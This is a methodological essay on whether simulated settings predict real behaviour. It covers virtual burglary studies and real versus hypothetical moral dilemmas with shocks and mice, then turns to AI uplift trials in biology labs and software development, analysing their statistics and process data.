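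There is some evidence that both students and burglars respond to deterrents in a virtual neighborhood. In *Virtual burglary* (2017), van Gelder, Nee and colleagues gave 77 male undergraduates headsets and told them to burgle a virtual house. The students stole less and left sooner when the risk of being caught was higher, according to a summary in *Learning on the job*. For burglars, the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Virtual Burglary Project* lists a 2021 article by van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues titled *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*. Informal guardians are ordinary people, such as residents, who might notice a crime. Both findings suggest deterrence, but the studies used different treatments, so they can't establish whether students and burglars respond equally strongly. A direct test would show both groups the same street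 with and without a resident and compare the two effects, as driving researchers compare effects on a road and in a simulator.

Lack of expertise can change the size of an effect even if students and burglars react identically to what they see. Suppose that a new gate turns away half of the people who head for an end house. In the 2019 experiment, 73% of burglars and 49% of non-offenders chose one, so the share of each group that the gate would turn away is

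$$\text{burglars: } 0.5 \times 73\% = 36.5\% \qquad \text{non-offenders: } 0.5 \times 49\% = 24.5\%$$

A trial with non-offenders would then underestimate the gate's effect by about a third, because fewer of them would reach it. It would overestimate the effect of a measure at the front door, since non-offenders used the front more often.

Researchers still use students as stand-ins for burglars. Van Sintemaartensdijk's *Decision-making in residential burglary* describes a project that studies how accomplices make decisions together by having pairs of students pretend to be burglars. This may show how two people divide up a search, but it is less likely to show how they decide whether to trust each other, because neither student can inform on the other to the police.

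In *Examining Students' Understanding of Burglary Behaviour* (2025), Lunt and Talbot asked students to commit a mock burglary to find out how much they knew about how burglars operate, because students are burgled relatively often. The students weren't standing in for burglars, but the study still relies on an assumption about the response process, that what students do shows what they know. A student who enters at the front may not know that burglars often prefer the back, or she may know it but see no reason to bother when nobody real is watching. Asking her afterward would help to distinguish these explanations.

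In 2025, McClanahan, Wozniak and van Gelder introduced an open-access virtual environment for criminology, which may make it easier to compare students with offenders. A university without access to prisons could test students on the same virtual street that another team uses with prisoners. Both teams would have to give the same instructions, because a student told to "pretend to be a burglar" may act out what she has seen in films.

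### Caution when there is nothing to fear

Nee and colleagues argue that the virtual street recreates a crime well enough to produce the thoughts, emotions and behavior of a real burglary. The argument is persuasive about burglars' knowledge. Burglars chose end houses much more often than other prisoners did, which is hard to explain unless they were using something they had learned on real streets. Meenaghan also compared 37 burglars aged 18 to 21 with 33 older ones. Both groups showed signs of expertise, but the older men were better at searching the house and recognizing valuable goods, as one would expect if skill grows with practice.

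A burglar's movements through a virtual neighborhood don't show that he takes the same risks on a laptop as he does in real life. If he goes around the back of a house, he may be trying to avoid witnesses, or he may be following a habit he formed when witnesses mattered. The movement records look the same either way. A habit can survive in a simulator without danger, but researchers can learn little from it about how much danger he would accept for a bigger reward.

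A simple model of when to leave makes the difference clearer. If a burglar expects to find goods worth $g$ in the next minute, faces a probability $q$ of arrest during it, and would give up $L$ to avoid arrest, he should stay only if

$$g > qL$$

Suppose another minute in the house is worth £100 to him, the chance of arrest in that minute is 1%, and he would pay £20,000 to avoid arrest. Then $qL$ is £200, which is more than the minute is worth, so he should leave. In the simulator, $L$ is zero, so he should stay as long as there is anything left to find. He can use everything he knows about where people hide jewelry, which affects $g$, and still stay far longer than he would in a real house.

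The burglars in the 2019 experiment averaged a little over eight minutes inside. The researchers note that this is consistent with the "less than 15 minutes" burglars had reported in earlier interviews and the 8 to 12 minutes given by security websites. But the interview figure is the burglars' own estimate, not a measurement, and it is broad enough to fit almost any result.

Participants also rated how uncomfortable they felt, from 1 to 10. The burglars averaged 5.2 and the non-offenders 2.5, which Nee and colleagues take as a sign that the simulation brought back the experience of the crime. But the other offenders, who had no burglaries to remember, averaged 4.7. Something both groups of prisoners shared therefore better explains most of the gap between burglars and non-offenders. They may have regretted their past crimes in general, or disliked committing a mock crime in front of a researcher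 while serving a sentence. Like doctors beside a mannequin, people can be uneasy in a simulation for reasons unrelated to the danger it represents.

A simulated burglary may lack excitement as well as fear. Meenaghan found that thrill was an important motive early in a burglar's career, and someone who burgles partly for the thrill may choose differently when the house is on a screen. *The impact of emotion on offender decision-making* (2024) says that limited methods have held back research on such feelings, and it proposes virtual re-enactment as a remedy. Re-enactment will help only if it produces these feelings, which researchers would have to check separately.

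Researchers could test how much the missing danger matters by giving each participant some money at the start and taking it away if a virtual resident saw him. If burglars then left sooner or gave up on more houses, the usual simulation would be making them look bolder than they are. The stakes would have to be small, though. Prison policy limited payments to Sergiou's participants to €5, and a man who is casual about risking €5 might not be as casual about risking a year in prison.

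### The burglars who got caught

Some criminologists who interview active burglars dismiss prisoners as failed criminals. Nee and colleagues reply that burglars offend so often that today's active burglar is likely to be in prison next year. The police solve about 17% of burglaries in England and Wales. If every burglary carried the same independent chance of being caught, the probability of being caught at least once in ten burglaries would be

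$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

On that assumption, prison would eventually hold a fair sample of prolific burglars, but the chance surely varies from one burglar to another. For a burglar careful enough to run a 2% risk each time, the same formula gives only 18%. Prisons therefore probably hold too few of the most careful burglars, and a study that recruits there may underestimate how skilled burglars can be.

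The objection is weaker against the 2019 experiment than it might seem, because many of the burglars were in prison for other crimes, and 17 of the 56 had no burglary convictions. Reviews of interview studies also find that active and imprisoned burglars describe their choice of targets similarly, although this compares only what the two groups say.

Selection bias is harder to dismiss for questions about risk. Men who underestimate the chance of arrest are more likely to end up in prison, which would make a prison sample bolder than burglars in general. But arrest may also have made them more cautious. They were probably also more sober than usual, since many active burglars use drugs, which can weaken impulse control. Nee and colleagues suggest that well-practiced routines may survive intoxication. If so, a sober prisoner could still show researchers how he searches a bedroom, but he might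 turn down a house he would have broken into when high.

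## Choices about harm when people know the harm is not real

The virtual burglaries can't show whether people choose differently when they believe someone will suffer, because nobody lost anything in them. Psychologists have studied this with electric shocks, using victims ranging from a stranger down the corridor to a computer character.

### Twenty pounds or another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave twenty people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive twenty electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could pay up to £1. A full pound canceled it, a smaller sum weakened it, and paying nothing left it at its strongest. At the end, a random multiplier could increase the remaining money to as much as £200.

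To make this believable, the researchers had the participant meet the other volunteer, feel a weak sample shock, and watch a hand react to each shock on video. The other volunteer was working with the researchers, and the videos were old recordings of real shocks. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

The researchers also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real. But participants who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, while those who read the description said they would keep £1.53. Everyone in the first group kept some money, while only 7% of the second group said they would.

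Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. The readers had to say whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop the shocks. Their average and standard deviation (£5.43) are what we would see if two of them had said they would keep all £20 and the other 24 had said they would keep nothing. The people in the laboratory could pay 40 pence a time, which let them keep some money without leaving the other volunteer to the strongest shocks.

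Disbelief could also have inflated the gap, because anyone who thought the shocks were fake could keep real money without hurting anyone. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who had serious doubts. Among the rest, the fifteen who believed most firmly still kept £11.75, so disbelief can't explain much of the difference.

### When both the money and the shocks are imaginary

In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tried three more versions in which everyone knew nothing was real. One was a longer written description. In another, people worked through the twenty choices on a computer. The third, "near-real" version added the meeting and the sample shock, but the researchers told people to imagine the money and the pain.

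People kept more money at each step, and the fifteen people in the near-real version kept about as much as those who had believed in the shocks ($p = 0.91$). Because these groups are small, the true difference could be as large as £3.50 in either direction, assuming their answers were about equally spread out. That is still much less than the £11 gap in the first study.

FeldmanHall and colleagues argue that a short description leaves people to imagine the situation. The rule against hurting others comes easily to mind, while imaginary money doesn't tempt them much. In a richer setting, people have less to imagine, and the prospect of gain affects them more. The researchers connect this with the "hot–cold empathy gap", the idea that calm people fail to predict how they will choose when their emotions are aroused.

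This explains why context matters, but it is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that actual "money on the table" drove the choices in the first study. The near-real version involved no actual money, and people chose much the same. It is also odd that people kept more after meeting the person they were supposedly going to hurt. Perhaps the sample shock reassured them. In the real version, this low-level shock was weaker than those they could inflict, and participants rated its pain only 3.25 out of 10.

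People in the two versions could make the same choices on average but for different reasons. Someone who believes the shocks are real may weigh money against a stranger's pain, while someone who knows they are imaginary may treat the task as a game and try to finish with the most money. The participants who believed in the shocks rated their distress after each shock. Similar ratings in the near-real version would have been some evidence that both groups were making the same kind of decision.

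### Five mice or one

FeldmanHall's participants could gain by letting someone suffer. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) studied a choice that offered participants no gain. They based it on the philosophers' problem of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Each participant, a Belgian student, entered a laboratory with two cages wired to a shock machine. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse in the other. The students didn't know that the machine never delivered a shock.

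Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the five mice take the shock. Among 83 others who read about the same situation, 34% said they would do the same. Students were more willing to harm one mouse themselves to spare five others when they thought the harm was real. Counting only "harmful choices" would hide how this result differs from FeldmanHall's, where the real setting led people to accept more suffering in total.

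Before the experiment, the students had rated ten written dilemmas for how acceptable it was to sacrifice one to save several. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about the imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did about the real ones. Measures of empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of thinking didn't predict the real decision either. However, students who had rated sacrifice as more acceptable pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable.

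The lack of prediction drew the most criticism. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, objected that Bostyn and colleagues hadn't tested whether the link was really weaker for the real mice, the same gap as in the claim about burglars and bedroom floors. Each extra point of approval on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 for imaginary mice and by 1.35 for real ones. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.35 and 0.36 on the logarithmic scale, so a rough test of the difference is

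$$z = \frac{\ln 2.14 - \ln 1.35}{\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.36^2}} \approx 0.9$$

which is well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Evans and Brandt's own test found no significant difference either.

In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accept the point but reply that their study was far too small for this test. They still regard it as good evidence that written dilemmas don't predict real behavior. That seems too confident. The 95% interval around the 1.35 runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the data are compatible with no link and also with one as strong as for the imaginary mice. The timing also differed. The students who read about the mice had just rated the ten dilemmas, while those who saw the cages had rated them one or two weeks earlier and so had less reason to answer consistently.

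### Did the students believe in the shocks?

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, suggested that psychology students might suspect any shock machine because Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, which used fake shocks, are so famous. When Bostyn and colleagues asked students afterward how sure they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%, and twelve students had been completely certain.

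Bostyn and Roets reply that the results stayed the same when they left out the most skeptical students, and that the level of skepticism did not alter any of the findings. Most students also felt very uncomfortable, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7. Colman and colleagues are not convinced that discomfort proves belief, and Slater's experiment with a virtual victim supports them, since people there were uneasy about shocks they knew were fake. But the 55% may be too high, because the students gave it after the timer had reached zero and nothing had happened, when they could easily have felt that they had known all along.

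Doubt also matters less for this choice than for FeldmanHall's. A student who thinks the machine has a probability $b$ of working expects $5b$ mice to suffer if she does nothing and $b$ if she presses the button. Pressing is better for the mice on average whether $b$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Doubt might make her less upset by the decision or care less about it, but it doesn't clearly favor either option.

Bostyn's group later removed the doubt by using real shocks on people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two of the researchers' assistants receive a painful shock or give it to a third. This time, answers to written dilemmas "moderately predict" what people did, though in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "very modest". In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) asked 301 people to choose which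 other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their answers to imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier helped to predict their choices. Hypothetical answers now seem to help predict real decisions, but not well enough to be used in place of them.

The study with human victims also asked people for their reasons, which didn't fit neatly into the usual philosophical categories. Someone who let two people take the shock might have been refusing to cause harm or avoiding responsibility. One participant thought the pair at least had each other, while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. About a third of participants switched when they faced the choice again, mostly to share out the pain, though their button presses alone would have shown only inconsistency.

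People are sometimes less willing to intervene when the choice is real. In an earlier experiment by Colman and colleagues, participants could save five Ugandan orphans from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. Among British participants, 91% said they would do it, but only 80% did when the meals were real. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%. Bostyn and Roets point out that the children were on another continent and would have had no extra meals without the experiment, so this is a different kind of harm from a shock in the same room.

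### A victim everyone knew to be virtual

In Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told people to give a stranger increasingly strong shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated the procedure without the deception. The victim was a computer-generated woman on a life-size screen, and all the participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

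Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout. She complained, demanded to stop, and near the end slumped forward and went silent. Another eleven saw her only briefly, then received her answers as text, without any protests.

| | Visible victim | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 of 23 | 11 of 11 |
| Had wanted to stop | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
| Heart rate at rest, at the start and at the end | 70, 74, 78 | 78, 82, 79 |
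| Median wait before shocking her when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, was also higher in the visible group, especially for the later shocks. Two participants admitted trying to help her by stressing the correct answer as they read out the options. Eight repeated the question when she didn't reply.

Slater and colleagues conclude that people tend to respond to such a situation as if it were real, even though they know it isn't. In their account, participants know explicitly that nobody is suffering, but everything they see and hear gives them an implicit sense that somebody is. Heart rates alone would be weak evidence, since a violent film can also raise them. The researchers put more weight on participants waiting for an answer, because people don't do this with a character in a film.

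Participants may simply have waited because they expected a late answer, though, since the visible woman had sometimes paused to think earlier in the test. Waiting and repeating the question show that they treated her as someone who could hear them, but not necessarily that they worried about her. Those who tried to help her provide better evidence of concern, but there were only two. The text-only group neither saw her nor heard her protest, so the experiment can't show which of these upset people.

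The 17 out of 23 and Milgram's 65% do not show that people are about equally obedient in virtual reality. The virtual woman protested less violently than Milgram's actor, and the experimenter reminded people that they could stop. Slater and colleagues also excluded one participant who had stopped after five shocks and another who had planned to leave early. Milgram's own results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of his experiment and found that 43.6% of 740 people gave the maximum shock.

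The interviews are more informative about the role of knowing. Some participants said they could continue only by repeatedly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. Knowing this made them more willing to give the shocks, but it didn't remove their distress. Instructors who use a fiction contract want trainees to do the opposite and set that knowledge aside.

### Being there and believing it

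The experiments' results seem to conflict partly because "real" and "hypothetical" scenarios differ in two ways. A person may face the situation or only read about it, and may or may not believe that someone will be hurt.

| | Reads about the situation | Acts in the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the harm is real | No group | FeldmanHall's real version, Bostyn's mice (with doubts) |
| Knows the harm is not real | FeldmanHall's and Bostyn's written versions | FeldmanHall's near-real version, Slater's virtual victim |

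Bostyn and colleagues compared the bottom left of the table with the top right, so the different choices could come from believing in the shocks or from standing in front of the cages with a timer running. An earlier study, *Virtual Morality* (Francis and colleagues, 2016), suggests that the setting matters. According to Bostyn and colleagues, it found that people may be more willing to sacrifice one person for several in a virtual scene than in a written one, although neither harms anyone. Isolating the effect of belief would have required another group that stood in front of the same cages but knew the machine was switched off.

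Slater's experiment can show that people react to a victim they know is fictional. It had no group that believed the victim was real, so it can't show how much more people would react to a real person. Only FeldmanHall's near-real version allows something close to that comparison, and in it belief made little difference to the average result.

The situations also gave people different reasons to act. Cambridge participants could make money by allowing pain, Ghent students could reduce the total pain by causing some, and the main incentive for Slater's participants was to please the experimenter. A more vivid setting can strengthen any of these reasons as well as sympathy for the victim, so people do not consistently become kinder or crueler when harm is real.

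### Willingness, distress and competence

Willingness to harm is whether a person chooses to cause harm, distress is how bad they feel while doing it, and competence is how well they can carry out the task if they try. One can change without the others. In Bostyn's study, students with more empathy for animals felt worse about the choice but were no less likely to press the button. Of the 23 people who could see and hear the virtual victim in Slater's study, twelve wanted to stop but only six did.

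None of these experiments measured competence, because pressing a button or declining to spend a pound takes no skill. Uplift trials do measure it, but their volunteers aren't asked to do anything harmful and have little reason to feel guilty. FeldmanHall's result is therefore no reason to adjust a trial's success rate up or down, even if it shows that ordinary people accept more harm than they expect to.

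Suppose that 40% of volunteers complete a harmless task. Researchers then tell a second group, falsely, that success will hurt somebody. Half refuse to start, and 30% of the rest succeed:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{willing}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{willing}) = 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$$

The fall from 40% to 15% would be a poor guide to how misusers would perform, because they have already decided to cause harm. Only the fall from 40% to 30% could be relevant to them, and only if something like nerves caused it, which would affect misusers as well as the volunteers who agreed to start. If the cause was guilt that misusers wouldn't feel, the harmless version would give a better estimate of what they could do, and making the trial feel more real could make its result less accurate.

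Even the 30% would be hard to interpret, because people who agree to start may differ from those who refuse, and some who agree may hold back without saying so. Slater's two participants who stressed the right answers gave shocks as instructed while trying to make them unnecessary. A volunteer who disliked where a task was heading could work slowly or make a deliberate mistake, and her result would look like a lack of skill.

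## Chat logs, screen recordings and keystrokes in AI uplift trials

When a volunteer fails a laboratory task, chat logs and other process data can help show whether she lacked the skill, lost patience or followed bad advice from a chatbot. These records are especially important for the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which so few people succeeded that the main result is weak evidence for or against uplift.

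### Nine successes among 153 novices

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About four-fifths of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. They attended 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells growing, assembling DNA, producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from a genetic sequence, but the tasks used unrelated materials so that nobody could carry out the whole process.

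All participants first had four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with chatbots and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The chatbot group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

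The researchers paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. If completing it meant staying until the end, the pay rewarded attendance more than success. The researchers also forbade participants to study the tasks at home, blocked email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post.

Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. Participants labeled their samples with secret codes, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two groups' together.

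Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes, a trial of this size has little power to detect a difference between the groups.

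The chatbots looked more useful for growing cells, where 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group ($p = 0.059$). The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, but the interval again included no effect.

### Ahead at 21 steps out of 22

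The researchers divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring one into 22 steps, beginning with participants reporting that they had started, and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the chatbot group than of the comparison group reached every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps within a task follow one another and an early lead persists at later steps. For example, chatbots might get 60 people to start a task instead of 50 and make no difference after that. If half of each group dropped out at every step, the chatbot group would still lead by 30 to 25 at the next step and by about 15 to 12 at the one after. Hong and colleagues allowed for this with a model that uses only the furthest step each person reached in a task. Depending on the task, the model gave a probability of 81% to 96% that chatbots helped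 people get further.

The figures for growing cells show roughly at what stage the help came. Participants reached a milestone when they kept their cells alive through the first of three rounds of growth.

| | Chatbot group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the milestone | 58 of 77 (75%) | 49 of 76 (64%) |
| Completed the task | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |
| Completed it, among those who reached the milestone | 53 of 58 (91%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |

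Most of the 14-point gap at the end already existed at the milestone. This supports the explanation that chatbots mainly helped people get started, but only weakly, because the participants who reached the milestone no longer form randomly assigned groups. If chatbots helped some weaker participants reach it, the last row understates how much chatbots helped afterward.

In the DNA task, chatbots seem to have made people faster but no more accurate. The chatbot group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. This may be because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, as the chat transcripts show. These errors weaken the explanation that participants ignored good advice. But the novices' lack of knowledge probably contributed too, since people who know more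 are better able to recognize wrong answers.

### Twenty-three prompts a day

The chatbot group averaged 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes, so a lack of use can't explain why chatbots made little difference. Individual use over the whole study ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could show a chatbot something that a novice can't describe. The true share may be lower because the count excludes uploads to Anthropic's Claude, whose data included no files. The training had covered image tools, so participants should have known they could upload images. They may have thought it wouldn't help, or found it awkward to take photographs in the middle of an experiment. Asking them at the end of the day could have revealed their reasons, which can't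 be determined from the log.

Hong and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have made the chatbots more useful. If so, we might expect heavier users to have done better, but neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship between use and success.

The lack of a clear link between heavier chatbot use and success is weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, for two reasons. First, each extra standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship. Second, people who are struggling ask more questions, which can hide the chatbot's benefit. In a hypothetical trial, capable participants might send 10 prompts a day and see their success rate rise from 60%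 to 75% because of the chatbot, while struggling participants might send 35 and rise from 40% to 75%. Heavy and light users would then succeed equally often, even though the chatbot had helped both. To measure the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by limiting some people to 10 prompts a day.

### Effort, frustration and faith in chatbots

Participants also rated the effort and frustration of each task every day they worked on it. In the last week, effort averaged 5.1 in the chatbot group and 5.4 in the internet group, a small difference given that individuals typically differed from the average by about 2 points. Frustration averaged 4.1 in the chatbot group and 4.5 in the internet group. These small differences weaken two explanations: that chatbot users relaxed and let the chatbot do the work, and that people without chatbots became too frustrated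 to continue. But the last week's ratings exclude people who had already left.

Between weeks two and eight, people who had chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Hong and colleagues argue that the chatbot users' loss of confidence reflects the limits of the chatbots rather than the difficulty of the tasks, because both groups found the work about equally frustrating. The wrong answers in the transcripts fit that explanation.

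The change in beliefs could also have arisen without any difference in how well the groups did. Most people in both groups failed at most tasks, and those with a chatbot could blame it, while the others could blame not having one. The change in beliefs is therefore poor evidence of how much the chatbots helped, and a trial of programmers shows how wrong such beliefs can be.

### A slowdown that nobody noticed

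Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Developers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers then decided at random whether each one allowed AI. They measured the effect as a change in working time:

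$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer when they could use it. They could judge time fairly well in general, since their predictions for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. A researcher who relied on interviews would therefore have reported a speedup.

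To find out how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of screen recordings. The labelers had to know how to program and how to use Cursor, the AI code editor that most of the developers used. They marked when each activity began and ended, to within about ten seconds, and gave it one of 27 labels, such as reading code, writing code, running tests or waiting for an AI reply. If a developer switched between reading and writing, the labelers marked the stretch as writing if writing took up more than half of it. For AI use, they followed the whole sequence, from the prompt and the wait to whether the developer kept the code and then had to clean it up. They could choose "unknown" when they weren't sure.

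Most of these labels describe something visible, but one was for developers who seemed to be thinking, and another was for developers who seemed to have left the computer. In a recording, both appear as a motionless screen. METR staff checked one in ten submissions and paid a bonus for accurate timing. That discourages carelessness, but the checkers see the same recording, so they can't tell thinking from absence either.

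The researchers then discarded recordings with rule-breaking, technical faults or a large difference between the recording's length and the time the developer reported, which left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. These shares may not hold for all their work, because the labelers started with the shorter recordings.

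### Testing explanations one at a time

Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible contributors to the slowdown and compared each with the recordings, surveys and timings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on ten. Some of the checks were simple:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers used AI when it was forbidden | 54 recordings of AI-free tasks | 3 cases, at least one apparently accidental |
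| Developers ignored AI when they could use it | 44 recordings of tasks that allowed AI | No AI use in about 16% |
| Developers misreported their working time | Length of recordings in place of reported time | 25% slowdown instead of 24% on the same tasks |
| AI replies took too long | Share of time spent waiting | About 4% |
| AI code needed a lot of checking and repair | Share of time spent on it | About 9% |

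The last two rows allow a rough piece of accounting. If a task takes 1.19 times as long with AI, and we remove the time spent waiting, checking and repairing, what remains is

$$1.19 \times (1 - 0.04 - 0.09) \approx 1.04$$

which is still slightly longer than the task would have taken without AI. So these activities could account for most of the slowdown, but not quite all of it. This is bookkeeping and doesn't establish a cause, since a developer who skipped the checking might have spent longer fixing mistakes later.

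The developers were free not to use AI, so allowing it should not have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Overconfidence is therefore a good explanation for why they kept using it. Some may also have preferred slower work that felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

It is less clear whether the study itself encouraged the developers to use AI too much. Several said it sometimes had. The researchers compared developers who said they had used AI normally with those who said they had experimented or used it as much as possible. The paper's text reports no clear difference, but the chart's caption says the second group was slowed more. Chat logs alone couldn't settle this, because a prompt written out of habit looks like one written to please a researcher.

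Some of these comparisons rest on very little data, as a correction to the paper shows. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might reverse the slowdown. A second developer later corrected an earlier answer and reported having more than 100 hours. When that developer's tasks were included, the estimated speedup for experienced users fell to roughly zero.

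### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools (METR, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). This time METR's estimates pointed toward a speedup. The estimated change in working time was −18% for developers who had been in the first study (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new recruits (interval −15% to +9%).

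METR doesn't trust these numbers because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentator complains that people still shared the 18% as a finding.

Random assignment can't correct for developers' choice of which tasks to submit, because they choose before the tasks are assigned. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If she submits all ten, the experiment should find an average saving of 26%. If she withholds the four with the larger saving because she would hate to do them without AI, it should find 10%. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion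 that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

One developer gave a warning after the first study, saying the AI-free tasks made them unlikely to join another. Process data didn't reveal the scale of the problem because it can't include tasks that never enter the experiment, and METR learned about it by asking developers. Biology trials could face the same problem as people come to rely on chatbots. Hong and colleagues had to exclude anyone who refused random assignment, but future researchers should count those people and ask why they refused.

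### Ten people under observation

Computer records also don't show what happens at the laboratory bench. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory watched ten employees with no laboratory experience attempt a standard three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each person could try twice, and an expert helped people who got stuck, for instance by suggesting another prompt.

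Three of the five people without ChatGPT and four of the five with it completed the procedure, but a later chemical test confirmed the intended product for only two and three of them, respectively. Five people per group is far too few to estimate uplift, and the expert's help makes the success rates even harder to interpret. The Los Alamos researchers acknowledge both problems and put more weight on what they observed than on the success rates.

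In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that took visual and spoken input and replied aloud. The researchers had expected novices to like this, but people found it distracting and mostly went back to text. ChatGPT also told them to press red buttons on machines that had none. A chat log would contain the instruction, but only someone in the room or familiar with the equipment would realize that the button didn't exist. The later text-only version seemed to solve this, though some volunteers said that its long answers slowed them down, which would look the same as diligent reading in a log of screen time.

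The researchers recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would help with the 22 steps in the larger trial. If everyone started the last segment with the same correct materials, a difference between the groups in that segment couldn't be due to who had completed the earlier ones.

Their advice on numbers is less convincing. They suggest making the chatbot group about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which they justify by the wish to detect help that succeeds about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up isn't the chance of succeeding. And even if 1% of chatbot users did succeed, the probability of seeing at least one success among 100 people would be only

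$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

### Should researchers ask people what they think?

The Los Alamos researchers advise observers to record how people interact with the AI system without inferring what they think or feel. They also recommend having several observers take notes independently. This is sensible advice for observers. If a volunteer stares at a dish for a minute, one observer may write that she is confused and another that she is being careful. Both can agree that she looked at the dish for a minute, then asked the chatbot about its color.

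Researchers who record only actions have to guess what a volunteer was thinking. A volunteer asked to think aloud might say, "I don't believe this, but I'll try it anyway." That remark matters for a claim about misusers, because someone with more at stake might have checked the answer first. Without such remarks, researchers can describe where novices go wrong, but they often can't tell whether a more determined person would have made the same mistake.

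Fox and colleagues found that plain thinking aloud usually has little effect on accuracy, but it might still reduce the measured uplift in a trial. People have to put a problem into words to ask a chatbot about it, and if doing so helps them, that help is part of the benefit of having a chatbot. Asking everyone to think aloud might give the internet group some of the same benefit.

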